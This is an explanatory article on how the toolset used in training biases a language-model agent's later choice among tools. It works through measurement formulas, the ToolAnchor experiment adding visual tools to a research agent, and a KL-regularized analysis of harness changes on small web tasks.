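# How the tools a language model is trained with bias its later choice among tools

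## How a language model chooses a tool, and how a preference is measured

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself, it only produces text. To find today's weather, run a calculation or edit a file, it needs a tool. A tool is an outside function, such as a web search or a code interpreter, that the model can call by writing the function's name and arguments. A model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly is called an agent.

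Developers usually train an agent with a fixed set of tools. The people who deploy it then change the set: a company adds a search over its own files, a supplier renames a function, or somebody replaces an old browser with a faster one. The agent keeps its habits from training, which can lead it to favor a tool only because that tool was available then. How strong this effect is and whether it does any harm depend on how the agent chooses a tool and how one measures its preference.

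### A tool call, step by step

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses the example of a user asking for the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a list of tool descriptions. Each description gives a tool's name (here `get_weather`), its purpose, and its parameters (the arguments it accepts and their types). The toolset is all the tools available for the task.

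The list reaches the model as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Define tools* prints the template, which contains a sentence announcing that tools are available, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, and then any standing instructions from the developer. Instead of an answer, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text containing the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris". Software around the model reads the call, runs the function, and adds the result (25 degrees, say) to the conversation as more text. The model then receives the whole conversation again and writes either a final answer or another call. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." It sees the function's description and results, but not its code.

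The prompts, tools and control code that do all this are called the harness. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, points out that an agent in a harness always has existing context, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and its own earlier calls with their results. A harness with thousands of tools often runs a search first and shows the model only a shortlist. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as standard. If the search leaves out a tool, the model can't choose it, whatever its preferences.

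### The choice as a probability distribution

At each position in the text the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) gives the usual notation, P(x_t | x_<t), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. A tool name is a few tokens long, so the probability of calling a tool is a product:

P(tool | prompt) = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt, first token) × …

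A model might have to choose among three tools, `get_weather`, `get_news` and `send_email`. If "get" has probability 0.9 and "send" 0.1, and "weather" follows "get" with probability 0.8, then the tools have probabilities 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so it would call `get_weather` every time on this prompt, and a 72 percent preference would look like a fixed rule. Higher temperatures weaken a preference without removing it. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised the temperature of GPT-3.5 from 0 to 2, their combined measure of bias fell only from about 0.350 to 0.285.

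These probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, changed which tool a model called by editing its hidden state, the internal list of numbers from which it computes its next token. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from two or three requests that called for it. They then took the difference between two tools' averages and added a scaled copy of it to the hidden state on a new request. In eight models, this switched the call to the chosen target for 56 to 78 percent of tool pairs, while random changes of the same size switched at most 3 pairs in 210. The method never switched a call from one tool beginning with "get" to another, because an edit at the last layer affects only the first token of the name.

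Many models write out their reasoning before they call a tool, but they may have already chosen the tool by then. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model name a tool immediately. Four Qwen3 models named the same tool at every cut, including the one before any reasoning, in 96 to 99 percent of cases, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 87 to 93 percent. Each task asked for a single choice from a fixed list, and many may have had obvious answers, so reasoning could matter more in long tasks. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that reasoning will correct a model's habitual choice of tool.

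### Where tools enter training

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. That text includes program code and software manuals, so the model is trained on the names of popular tools before anyone gives it a toolset. All later training is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs, in this case recorded sequences of tool calls. For each token in a recording, training adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Probabilities sum to one, so the alternatives become less probable. These collections of recordings can be large. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), reports that ToolLLM's developers used ChatGPT to generate recordings covering more than 16,000 real online services. The survey also describes a self-supervised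 method, Toolformer, in which a model inserted tool calls into its own training text and kept those that made the text easier to predict.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses no recordings. The model makes its own attempts at a task and receives a reward, usually for a correct final answer, and training then raises the probability of whatever it wrote in the attempts that scored well. GRPO, a common method, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

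score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two attempts out of eight succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In the basic version, every token of an attempt gets the same score, so a pointless web search in a successful attempt also becomes more probable. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Many RL set-ups also penalize the model for drifting from its behavior before RL, called the reference policy.

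None of these methods compares a tool in the training set with one that was absent from it. If every prompt offered a web search and a Python interpreter, the model learned when to write one name rather than the other, but not when an image search would work better than both. If somebody later adds an image search, the probability that the model chooses it depends on how the model generalizes from the tool's description.

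The training data do not determine whether that generalization succeeds. A model may have learned to read the descriptions and write the name of the tool whose purpose fits the request, in which case it has a good chance of choosing the image search. Or it may have learned to write `web_search` whenever a question asks for a fact. With a fixed toolset, both rules earn the same reward, because the descriptions never change and so the model doesn't need to read them. Qi and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that to use unseen tools, a model must understand the documentation rather than rely on memorized call patterns.

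Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolAnchor*, use the term behavioral inertia for a trained agent's tendency to fall back on its old tools and routines when new tools are available. They argue that more RL alone is a poor fix, because an agent that rarely tries a new tool rarely earns a reward with it. If the agent calls the new tool in one attempt out of a hundred, a group of eight attempts has a 92 percent chance (0.99 to the eighth power) of containing no such call, and GRPO then has no use of the new tool to reinforce.

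Developers of commercial models deliberately use the same effect. Anthropic publishes fixed descriptions for a few common tools, including a command shell and a text editor, and calls these tools "trained-in". It says its model Claude has trained on thousands of successful runs with them and uses them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. The company gives no figures, and it is recommending its own format. But if the claim is right, a model's preference for a familiar tool is not simply a bias, because the model uses that tool better.

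### Measuring a preference

A tool preference is a tendency to choose one tool over another that the tools' usefulness for the task does not explain. Usefulness has to mean how useful each tool is to the particular model, which may be less skilled with new tools.

The simplest case is a set of interchangeable tools, where usefulness explains nothing and an unbiased model would spread its calls evenly. Blankenstein and colleagues, who built a benchmark of such sets, measure the departure from equal shares by the total variation distance:

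TV = ½ Σ |p_i − 1/K|

K is the number of tools and p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i. Suppose five weather services receive shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An equal share would be 0.2, so

TV = ½ (|0.6 − 0.2| + 4 × |0.1 − 0.2|) = ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4

A TV of 0.4 means that 40 percent of all calls would have to move to a different service to make the shares equal. The maximum for K services is 1 − 1/K, or 0.8 for five, and a model reaches it by sending every call to the same service. With two services the maximum is 0.5, so a TV of 0.4 would be far more lopsided.

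List order and chance can both distort the figure. Models tend to favor tools near the top of the list, and a model that always calls the first entry would score 0.8 on a list in fixed order, whichever service came first. Blankenstein and colleagues therefore run each request five times, rotating the list so that every service comes first once. The same model then scores 0 for services, and a second TV, computed over list positions, measures its preference for the first position. A model that picks among five services at random will still, by chance, have a TV of about 0.17 over 20 calls and about 0.04 over 500.

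A TV of 0.4 also does not show that training caused the preference. Testing that requires measuring the same model's shares before the training and using them in place of 1/K in the formula. If the favored service had already received 0.5 of the calls and each of the others 0.125, the training would account for a distance of only 0.1.

Equal shares are the wrong standard when one tool is better than the others. Suppose one of the five services gives a correct result 90 percent of the time and the other four do so 50 percent of the time. A model should always call the better service, but doing so gives it the worst possible TV. The better tool's share of the calls is more informative here, and so is the success lost, which is the best tool's success rate minus the rate the model achieves.

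| How the model spreads its calls | Better tool's share | TV | Success rate | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better service | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.6 to the better service, 0.1 to each other | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Equal shares | 0.2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 to one worse service, 0.1 to each other | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Two rows have the same TV of 0.4, but success falls more than twice as much in one as in the other. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) applies a similar standard to a related decision, whether to search the web at all. It compares the score a model gets from its own decisions with the score it would get from optimal ones.

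An experimenter can find the success rates by making the model use each tool in turn. Commercial interfaces offer a setting for this, although Anthropic does not allow it with extended reasoning. The test also distinguishes preference from inability, because an agent that succeeds with the new tool when forced to use it, but ignores it when free to choose, has a preference.

Both quantities are worth reporting because they can diverge when a model makes several calls per task. Ye gave agents groups of equivalent tools and changed which group worked without telling them. This tests habits formed within a session rather than in training, but the measurement problem is the same. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 sent only 25 percent of its calls to the working group but still completed 87 percent of its turns, because it called other groups alongside the right one.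 DeepSeek-V4-Pro sent 40 percent of its calls to the working group and completed 66 percent of its turns, so it looks better if only the share of calls is measured. GPT-5.5 completed more turns but made redundant calls, which take time and cost money in real use.

### Four ways a toolset can change

A tool can be added after training. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, an agent trained on a toolset U_old then works with U_old ∪ U_new, the old and new tools together. The agent completes some tasks the old way and never calls the new tool that would have done better. This failure is easy to miss because everything the agent learned still works.

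Renaming a tool changes only the name the model has to write. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports a test that renamed `calculate_distance_by_coords` to `Tool_a2fb`. The change should hardly affect a model that chooses by description. If accuracy drops, or the model keeps writing the old name, then part of what it learned was tied to the name.

A revised tool stays in the toolset but works differently, for instance with different parameters or a different output format. Choosing it may still be correct, in which case the errors come from calling it the old way. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this by giving agents trained on version 1.0 of a set of tool definitions a mildly changed version 1.1 and a more heavily changed version 2.0.

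When a tool disappears, its calls should ideally go to the best remaining tool. But a model calls a tool by writing its name as text, so unless the harness restricts the output to the names on the list, the model can keep calling the missing tool and get an error message each time. The useful measures are the share of calls that go to the missing tool and the model's success rate compared with that of an agent that never had the tool.

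Real updates combine these changes. Replacing an old browser with a new one both removes a tool and adds one, so an experimenter has to make each change separately to find out which caused the damage.

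## A research agent given three new visual tools

The simplest of these changes is to add tools and keep all the old ones. Liu and colleagues tried this on Tongyi DeepResearch, a research agent from Alibaba that answers difficult questions by searching the web, often over dozens of steps. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) lists five tools that the agent had during RL: a web search, a page reader, a Python interpreter, a Google Scholar search and a file parser. All of them return text, and the model can't see images.

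The training questions suited those tools. Before RL began, Alibaba's team dropped every question that the agent always failed or always solved, which would have removed any question that only an image search could answer. But the agent had already been trained on other tools, because an earlier stage included function calls from many simulated environments.

Liu and colleagues added three visual tools. An image descriptor passes the picture and a question about it to a separate vision model and returns the answer. A bounding-box extractor returns the coordinates of an object in the picture. A crop-and-image search cuts out that region and uses Google Lens to look for matching pictures. The tasks were 100 questions from VDR-Bench. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced this benchmark in *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* and designed it so that text searches and general knowledge are rarely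 enough to answer the questions. For example, a question might show a photograph containing a company's logo and ask where the company is headquartered.

### Calls to old and new tools

Two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, worked on the same questions with the same tools. The table gives the average number of calls per task.

| Tool | Tongyi DeepResearch | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
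|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.18 | 7.50 | 5.14 |
| Page reader | 9.62 | 4.42 | 2.72 |
| Other old tools | 0.98 | 2.06 | 0.52 |
| Image descriptor | 1.84 | 1.88 | 2.37 |
| Bounding-box extractor | 0.37 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| Crop-and-image search | 0.78 | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| All old tools | 34.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| All new tools | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| New tools' share of calls | 8% | 26% | 38% |

The shares overstate how much Tongyi DeepResearch neglected the new tools. It called them about 60 percent as often as the other two models did, but it called the old tools two and a half times as often as Gemini and four times as often as Qwen. Even with 5.0 calls to the new tools on top of its 34.8 calls to the old ones, the new tools' share would have been only 13 percent.

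It also used the image descriptor about as often as Gemini did. The shortfall is in the other two tools, which locate an object and search for it. This is surprising because the tool descriptions strongly recommend them, calling the crop-and-image search the "MOST POWERFUL tool" for identifying an object and instructing the agent to use it when a description of the picture isn't enough.

### How much of this is inertia?

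Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to behavioral inertia. The agent may instead have learned to keep searching for a long time, whatever the tools. More than a fifth of its SFT examples run past 32,000 tokens and contain more than ten tool calls, and Alibaba's team found that its accuracy rises with the number of steps it takes. Such an agent would make many text searches on the questions it is failing, even if it tried the visual tools first. The share of tasks with at least one image search would distinguish the two explanations better than the average number of calls.

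The comparison models don't settle the matter either. Gemini comes from another company and can process images itself. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is closer, with the same architecture and size, but Alibaba built Tongyi DeepResearch from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the model before any instruction training. The agent and the Instruct model therefore differ in all their training after the base model, not just in RL with five tools. Isolating the effect of RL would require comparing the agent with its own checkpoint from just before RL.

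It is also unclear whether the general-purpose models used the visual tools well. Zeng and colleagues found that models with a lot of general knowledge tend to avoid searching, a pattern the paper calls "lazy search". Prompting Gemini-2.5-Pro to search for cropped regions over several rounds raised its success on VDR-Bench from 16.2 to 30.0 percent without any training. A high share of visual calls also doesn't guarantee success. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), which studies a tool for cropping images, reports only marginal gains from training a model until it used the tool every time.

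*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) offers better-controlled evidence that training can make a model neglect a tool. It compares RL runs that start from the same model, with and without a tool for zooming into images. RL without the tool sharply reduced Qwen2.5-VL's later calls to it. Qwen3-VL could already use the tool, and its calls changed in similar ways in all the runs. These results fit the idea that a model carries preferences from training into a new setting, and they suggest that earlier experience with a tool protects against neglecting it later.

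Tongyi DeepResearch made some use of its new tools without being trained on them. Liu and colleagues report that its success on VDR-Bench rose from 7.5 to 16.6 percent when they added the tools. The lower figure comes from a different experiment, in which Zeng and colleagues replaced each picture with a written caption and gave the agent only a text search, so the gain is a rough estimate. Still, the agent would have been very unlikely to double its score if it did not use the new tools.

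Liu and colleagues also tested whether a single decision was causing the agent to fail. In each of 100 failed attempts at visual questions, a stronger model, the teacher, chose one step and rewrote the agent's reasoning and tool call there. The agent then continued on its own. As a control, the agent also resumed from its original history, to measure how often a second try succeeds by luck.

| Agent resumes from | Visual questions recovered | Text questions recovered |
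|---|---|---|
| Its original history | 11% | 4% |
| A step rewritten by GPT-5 | 17% | 6% |
| A step rewritten by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 23% | 9% |

Rewriting one step doubled the recovery rate on visual questions, so the agent could solve some of these tasks and had gone wrong at a particular point. But the teacher supplied new reasoning along with the new call, and either could have made the difference. Visual tools don't help with text questions, yet recovery roughly doubled there too, though from only four attempts to nine. Better reasoning therefore probably explains part of the gain on the visual questions as well.

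The paper's main example supports the same conclusion. The agent had to name the studio that made a game, given an image of a character in a green hood. After the file parser failed, the agent called the bounding-box extractor and then the crop-and-image search, as the tool descriptions recommend. Several results pointed to a game called EvoWorld.io, but the agent dismissed them as generic, ran a web search for green-hooded characters, and gave a wrong answer at step 93. The teacher's rewritten step also uses web search, an old tool, but follows up the EvoWorld.io lead. The mistake was therefore in reading the evidence, not in choosing the tool. Forcing the agent to call a visual tool while leaving its reasoning unchanged would have been a cleaner test of tool preference.

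### Why further RL adapts slowly

RL can only reinforce what the agent tries, which limits the obvious remedy of more RL with the new tools in the toolset. If the agent tries a new tool in one attempt out of a hundred, only about one in thirteen groups of eight attempts includes a call to that tool.

The attempt also has to succeed. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, give the probability that a group contains at least one successful attempt with the tool:

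P = 1 − (1 − qp)^N

q is the probability that an attempt uses the tool, p is the probability that such an attempt succeeds, and N is the group size. The table assumes a success rate of 20 percent.

| Probability of trying the tool | Group of 8 includes a call | Group of 8 includes a success with it | Group of 16 includes a success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 57% | 15% | 28% |
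| 30% | 94% | 39% | 63% |

Tongyi DeepResearch was probably far from the 1 percent case in the top row, where an agent almost never uses a tool. It averaged 0.78 image searches per task, and Liu and colleagues trained it with groups of 16. Unless a handful of tasks accounted for nearly all those searches, most groups would have included some. The agent's low success rate with the new tools was likely a bigger obstacle than how rarely it tried them.

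GRPO can even train an agent away from a tool that it uses badly. In a group of eight attempts, for example, two might use the new tool and fail, while three of the other six succeed without it. The average reward is then 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Training makes the two tool calls less likely, even if the tool was the right choice and the agent merely wrote a poor query.

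Kang and colleagues measured this in vision models that could use a Python interpreter, a web search and an image zoom. Throughout RL, the share of attempts with a tool call stayed between about 20 and 35 percent. Among questions where the model tried tools, all the tool-using attempts in the group failed on about 40 percent, while all the attempts without tools failed on about 25 percent. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had described the same problem as a "learning trap". Its model was much better at reasoning in text than at using its new visual operations, and many training questions didn't need those operations, so the model learned to avoid them under standard RL.

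Su and colleagues responded by adding a bonus for visual operations. The bonus shrinks as the model uses them more and disappears above a set rate of use. Such bonuses can also encourage useless calls. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased both the calls that fixed errors and the calls that caused them. Kang and colleagues instead keep the reasoning before a failed tool call and have the model rewrite the call several times, so that it practices using the tool in every extra attempt. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised average success by 1.8 points over ordinary GRPO.

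A penalty for diverging from the reference policy can also slow a model's adaptation, but Liu and colleagues set it to zero, so it can't explain the slow adaptation they saw.

### Correcting single decisions

Training on a large toolset from the start might avoid the problem, but it is expensive for a developer who already has a good agent. Liu and colleagues propose ToolAnchor as a cheaper way to extend an existing agent, by giving it examples of better decisions before RL. That order makes sense if, as *ToolVision* (2026) argues, RL in practice mostly sharpens behavior that SFT has already taught.

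The method first has the agent attempt 1,500 text questions and 1,500 visual ones with the full toolset. Two teacher models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, then review its failures. A teacher reads the whole attempt and picks the step where a different decision would most likely have changed the outcome. It then writes new reasoning and a new tool call for that step while seeing only what came before that step, which keeps it from including the answer or facts the agent found later. Most of the chosen steps fall within the first 10 to 20 steps. The teacher may also correct misuse of an old tool or a plain reasoning error.

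The next stage checks whether the correction helps. The agent resumes from the rewritten step three times, and the correction passes if at least one try gives the right answer. A separate judge model then decides whether the correction contributed to the success. About 34 percent of corrections passed the first check and 32 percent passed both.

This filter may be weaker than it looks. On visual questions, the agent recovered 11 percent of the time from its original history. If all questions were equally hard, three such tries would produce at least one success 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.89³) without any correction. The same calculation gives 12 percent for text questions. These figures are too high if the agent has no chance on some questions, but some corrections must still have passed by luck, and the judge rejected only about one in twenty of all that passed.

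In the last stage, the agent trains on the corrections that survived. SFT minimizes

loss = −log P(new reasoning, new call | history before that step)

so it raises the probability of the corrected decision and ignores the rest of the attempt. The agent therefore doesn't learn to copy a teacher's entire way of working. GRPO follows, with the full toolset and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It lets the agent practice the new decisions in complete attempts, and Liu and colleagues expect it to repair any damage that SFT did to older skills.

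### Results on visual and text tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on 500 questions from VDR-Bench and on two sets of mainly text-based tasks, GAIA and BrowseComp. GAIA contains 165 tasks for a general assistant, and BrowseComp consists of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web.

| Agent | VDR-Bench | GAIA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch, old tools only | 7.5% | 70.9% | 43.4% |
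| With visual tools, no further training | 16.6% | 70.3% | 42.5% |
| With visual tools and RL alone | 21.6% | 70.3% | 41.5% |
| With visual tools and ToolAnchor | 28.8% | 74.5% | 45.0% |
| Vision-DeepResearch | 37.8% | 55.2% | 18.5% |

RL alone added 5 points on the visual questions, and the full method added 12. The difference is 36 questions out of 500, which is unlikely to be due to chance. SFT on the checked corrections without RL also did worse than the full method, so both parts contributed.

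Whether the method worked by overcoming inertia is less clear. The full method used the judgment of two stronger models, which RL alone lacked. Liu and colleagues don't compare the method with ordinary imitation of the teachers' complete attempts, so we can't tell whether correcting single steps works any better. They also don't report how often the trained agent calls the visual tools. It may call them more often, or about as often but make better use of the results.

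The agent in the last row had far more training in visual search. *Vision-DeepResearch* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) started from a Qwen model that can see images, trained it on 30,000 recorded attempts, and then used RL on 15,000 questions. The model's success rate on VDR-Bench rose from 20.2 to 37.8 percent. Liu and colleagues describe its training set as five times the size of theirs, but that counts only the RL questions. The model's 9-point lead over ToolAnchor also reflects its ability to see the picture directly, so the gap doesn't measure how much inertia remained.

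On text tasks, the new tools did little harm even before training. The agent solved one fewer question on GAIA and about two fewer out of 200 on BrowseComp, though the BrowseComp baseline of 43.4 percent is Alibaba's result on all 1,266 questions. After training, ToolAnchor solved seven more GAIA tasks and five more BrowseComp tasks than the untrained agent with visual tools. These gains are also small and could easily be luck, since each task was tried only once. The agent at least kept its skill at text search while it learned to use the visual tools. Vision-DeepResearch, which is strong on pictures, solved fewer than half as many BrowseComp questions.

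## A web agent moved to a harness with more efficient actions

We can't tell from the Tongyi DeepResearch experiment how far the agent's choices were from the best ones, because nobody knows the best way to answer a hard research question with eight tools. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) made this measurable by using web tasks so small that a computer can work out the best policy exactly. A policy is the rule an agent acts by, which gives each available action a probability in every situation.

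The three tasks come from MiniWoB++, a collection of miniature web pages for testing agents. In the first, the agent ticks the checkboxes named in the instruction and submits the form. The second is the same, except that the labels are synonyms of the words in the instruction. In the third, the agent clicks five numbered tiles in ascending order. In each task, the agent can make at most ten decisions, and it receives a reward of 1 for completing the task exactly and 0 otherwise.

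Clicking a checkbox is simpler than calling a search engine, but the model still chooses by writing the name of an option. Each name is a single letter, so one token determines the action, and the researchers could read the model's probability for every option directly.

Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with 2 billion parameters, separately under six harnesses.

| Harness | What the model can do |
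|---|---|
| H0, direct | Make one click or submit the form at each decision |
| H1, batched clicks | As H0, or make any two clicks in one decision |
| H2, automatic gate | As H0, but a program checks submissions and tile clicks first, until it has rejected one |
| H3, verify tool | As H0, or call a program that checks a proposed action |
| H4, reviewer tool | As H3, but a second language model does the checking |
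| H5, revised instructions | As H0, with more detailed instructions |

The training was an unusually thorough kind of RL. A program computed the effect of every option in every situation the agent could reach, and training adjusted the weights based on those effects. The model therefore learned even about options it would almost never have tried.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The training rewards success but penalizes the model for moving away from the reference policy, in this case the untrained model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

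KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Here π(a) is the model's probability of choosing action a, π_ref(a) is the reference policy's probability, and the sum runs over all the actions. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For a single decision, training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

J is the regularized return, Q(a) is the expected reward from action a, and τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. Mu and colleagues set τ to 0.1. The policy with the highest J is

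π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π_ref(b) exp(Q(b)/τ)

The best policy is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this without calculus. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives

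Q(a) = τ log(π*(a) / π_ref(a)) + τ log Z

If we put this expression in place of Q(a) in the definition of J, the reference policy cancels out:

J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence can't be negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy and its return is τ log Z.

Dividing the probabilities of two actions a and b removes Z and gives the paper's central result:

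τ log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b) + τ log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b))

The left side is the log odds of the two actions multiplied by τ, which an observer can measure from the model's behavior. On the right, Q(a) − Q(b) is how much more useful a is than b under the training harness, and the last term is how much the model already favored a before RL. A perfectly trained model's choices therefore carry information about its harness, although its weights contain none of the harness's code. The paper's title refers to this.

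The last term is a tool preference in the strict sense, because it doesn't depend on how useful the tools are. Its size can't be measured from behavior alone. A model that calls one tool 20 times as often as another may have learned that the tool is better, or it may have started out 20 times as likely to call that tool, even though the two are equally good. Mu and colleagues prove that, in general, many combinations of rewards and reference policies lead to the same best policy.

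In tasks with several steps, Q(a) is the immediate reward plus 0.95 times the best regularized return from the next situation, averaged over the possible outcomes. The discount factor of 0.95 makes an early success worth more than a late one. With this definition of Q, the formula holds at every step.

Developers often train without this penalty, as Liu and colleagues did, or apply it imperfectly. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding model whose training objective has no KL term. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of adding the penalty in GRPO gives biased updates, so training this way doesn't exactly optimize the penalized objective.

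As τ approaches zero, the best policy always picks the most useful action, and the reference policy stops mattering as long as it gave that action some probability. Any remaining preference for a worse tool must then come from incomplete training. The formula may still be a rough guide, because *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the policies that solve a new task, RL on a model's own attempts tends toward those closest to the original model in KL divergence, even without an explicit penalty for distance.

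### Ceiling and mismatch

Suppose a model must choose between an old tool that succeeds 60 percent of the time and a new one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. The reference policy picks each tool half the time, and τ is 0.1. The best policy's odds of picking the new tool are exp((0.9 − 0.6)/0.1) = e³, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95 percent.

Mu and colleagues call the best possible return under a harness its ceiling, C. The amount by which a particular model falls short is its mismatch, M. The last formula for J therefore becomes

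return = ceiling − mismatch

In the example, the ceiling is τ log Z = 0.1 × log(0.5e⁶ + 0.5e⁹) = 0.836. A model that still picks the old tool 90 percent of the time succeeds in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 63 percent of cases. Its KL penalty is 0.037, which leaves a return of 0.593. The mismatch is τ times the KL divergence from the best policy:

M = 0.1 × [0.9 log(0.9/0.047) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.953)] = 0.242

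The two numbers add up to the ceiling of 0.836, apart from rounding.

| Policy | Picks the new tool | Success rate | KL penalty | Return | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the penalty | 95% | 0.886 | 0.050 | 0.836 | 0 |
| Always the new tool | 100% | 0.900 | 0.069 | 0.831 | 0.005 |
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.086 |
| Mostly the old tool | 10% | 0.630 | 0.037 | 0.593 | 0.242 |

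The best policy under the penalty succeeds slightly less often than one that always calls the new tool. The difference is small here because the reference policy is neutral. If the reference policy picked the old tool 90 percent of the time, the best policy would pick the new one only 69 percent of the time. At 99 percent, that would fall to 17 percent.

In that last case, a model could neglect a much better tool and still have no mismatch. The neglect would show up instead in the ceiling, which falls from 0.836 to 0.617. A low mismatch therefore means that a model meets its training objective, which includes staying close to its earlier behavior, but not that it chooses tools by usefulness.

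Over a longer task, the mismatch adds up:

M = τ × Σ_t 0.95^t × (average KL divergence from the best policy at step t)

The average covers the situations that the model itself gets into, so a bad habit does the most harm in situations that come up often. This is a version of an identity that O'Donoghue (2022) proved for a broad class of penalties in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value in regularized Markov decision processes*.

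The ceiling depends on the tools, the tasks and the reference policy, but not on the current weights, so further training under the same harness can raise the return only by reducing the mismatch. Changing the harness can alter both the ceiling and the mismatch. If a model does worse after its tools are updated, the new tools may be worse, or the model may not know how to use them yet.

### The same choices in a different layout

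Training moved every model toward the best policy for its own harness. The average squared error in the models' relative preferences among actions fell by 69 to 90 percent, and the drop was almost as large on new tasks as on the training tasks. Mu and colleagues then ran each of the six models under all six harnesses. Under every harness, the model trained with that harness came closest to the best policy for it.

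This is better evidence than the comparison of Tongyi DeepResearch with general-purpose models, because these six models differ only in the harness used for RL. But Mu and colleagues trained only one model per harness, and their measure of closeness gave equal weight to all reachable situations, including ones a model rarely gets into.

A second experiment changed only how the harness presented the task. The model trained under H0 received each web page as structured text with named fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. The researchers reversed the order of the fields, turned the menu of actions into a list, or assigned the letters to different actions. They kept the reference probabilities for each action fixed, so the best policy stayed the same.

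| Presentation | Situations where the model's top choice changed | Mismatch | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52% | 0.484 | −0.046 | 19.2% |
| Menu as a list | 9% | 0.023 | 0.415 | 86.0% |
| Letters shifted by one | 28% | 0.148 | 0.289 | 57.1% |
| Letters in reverse order | 30% | 0.130 | 0.308 | 68.2% |
| Letters assigned at random | 25% | 0.110 | 0.328 | 67.6% |

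Reversing the fields changed the model's top choice in about half of situations, and success fell from 85.0 to 19.2 percent. The order had never varied in training, so the model didn't need to learn to find a field by its name. The letters work like tool names, and reassigning them lowered success by 17 to 28 points even though the menu listed each letter's new meaning. The model evidently read the menu but had also learned to associate some letters with certain actions.

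The experiment lacks an important control because it doesn't test the untrained model with the same changes. Small language models are often sensitive to formatting, so some of this fragility may predate RL. We know that the trained model depended on the layout, but not how much of that dependence came from training.

Developers of larger models describe similar problems. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, a coding model trained in a single harness makes many more formatting errors when the format for tool calls changes and does worse when the harness arranges the conversation history differently. It also comes to rely on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop. The report cites these effects as a reason to train with several harnesses but gives no figures for them.

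Mu and colleagues split the error in a model's preferences after a change of harness into three parts:

error after the change = target shift + training residual + readout drift

The target shift is the change in the best preferences. The training residual is the error the model already had under its old harness. The readout drift is the change in the model's expressed preferences when its prompt changes but its weights stay the same.

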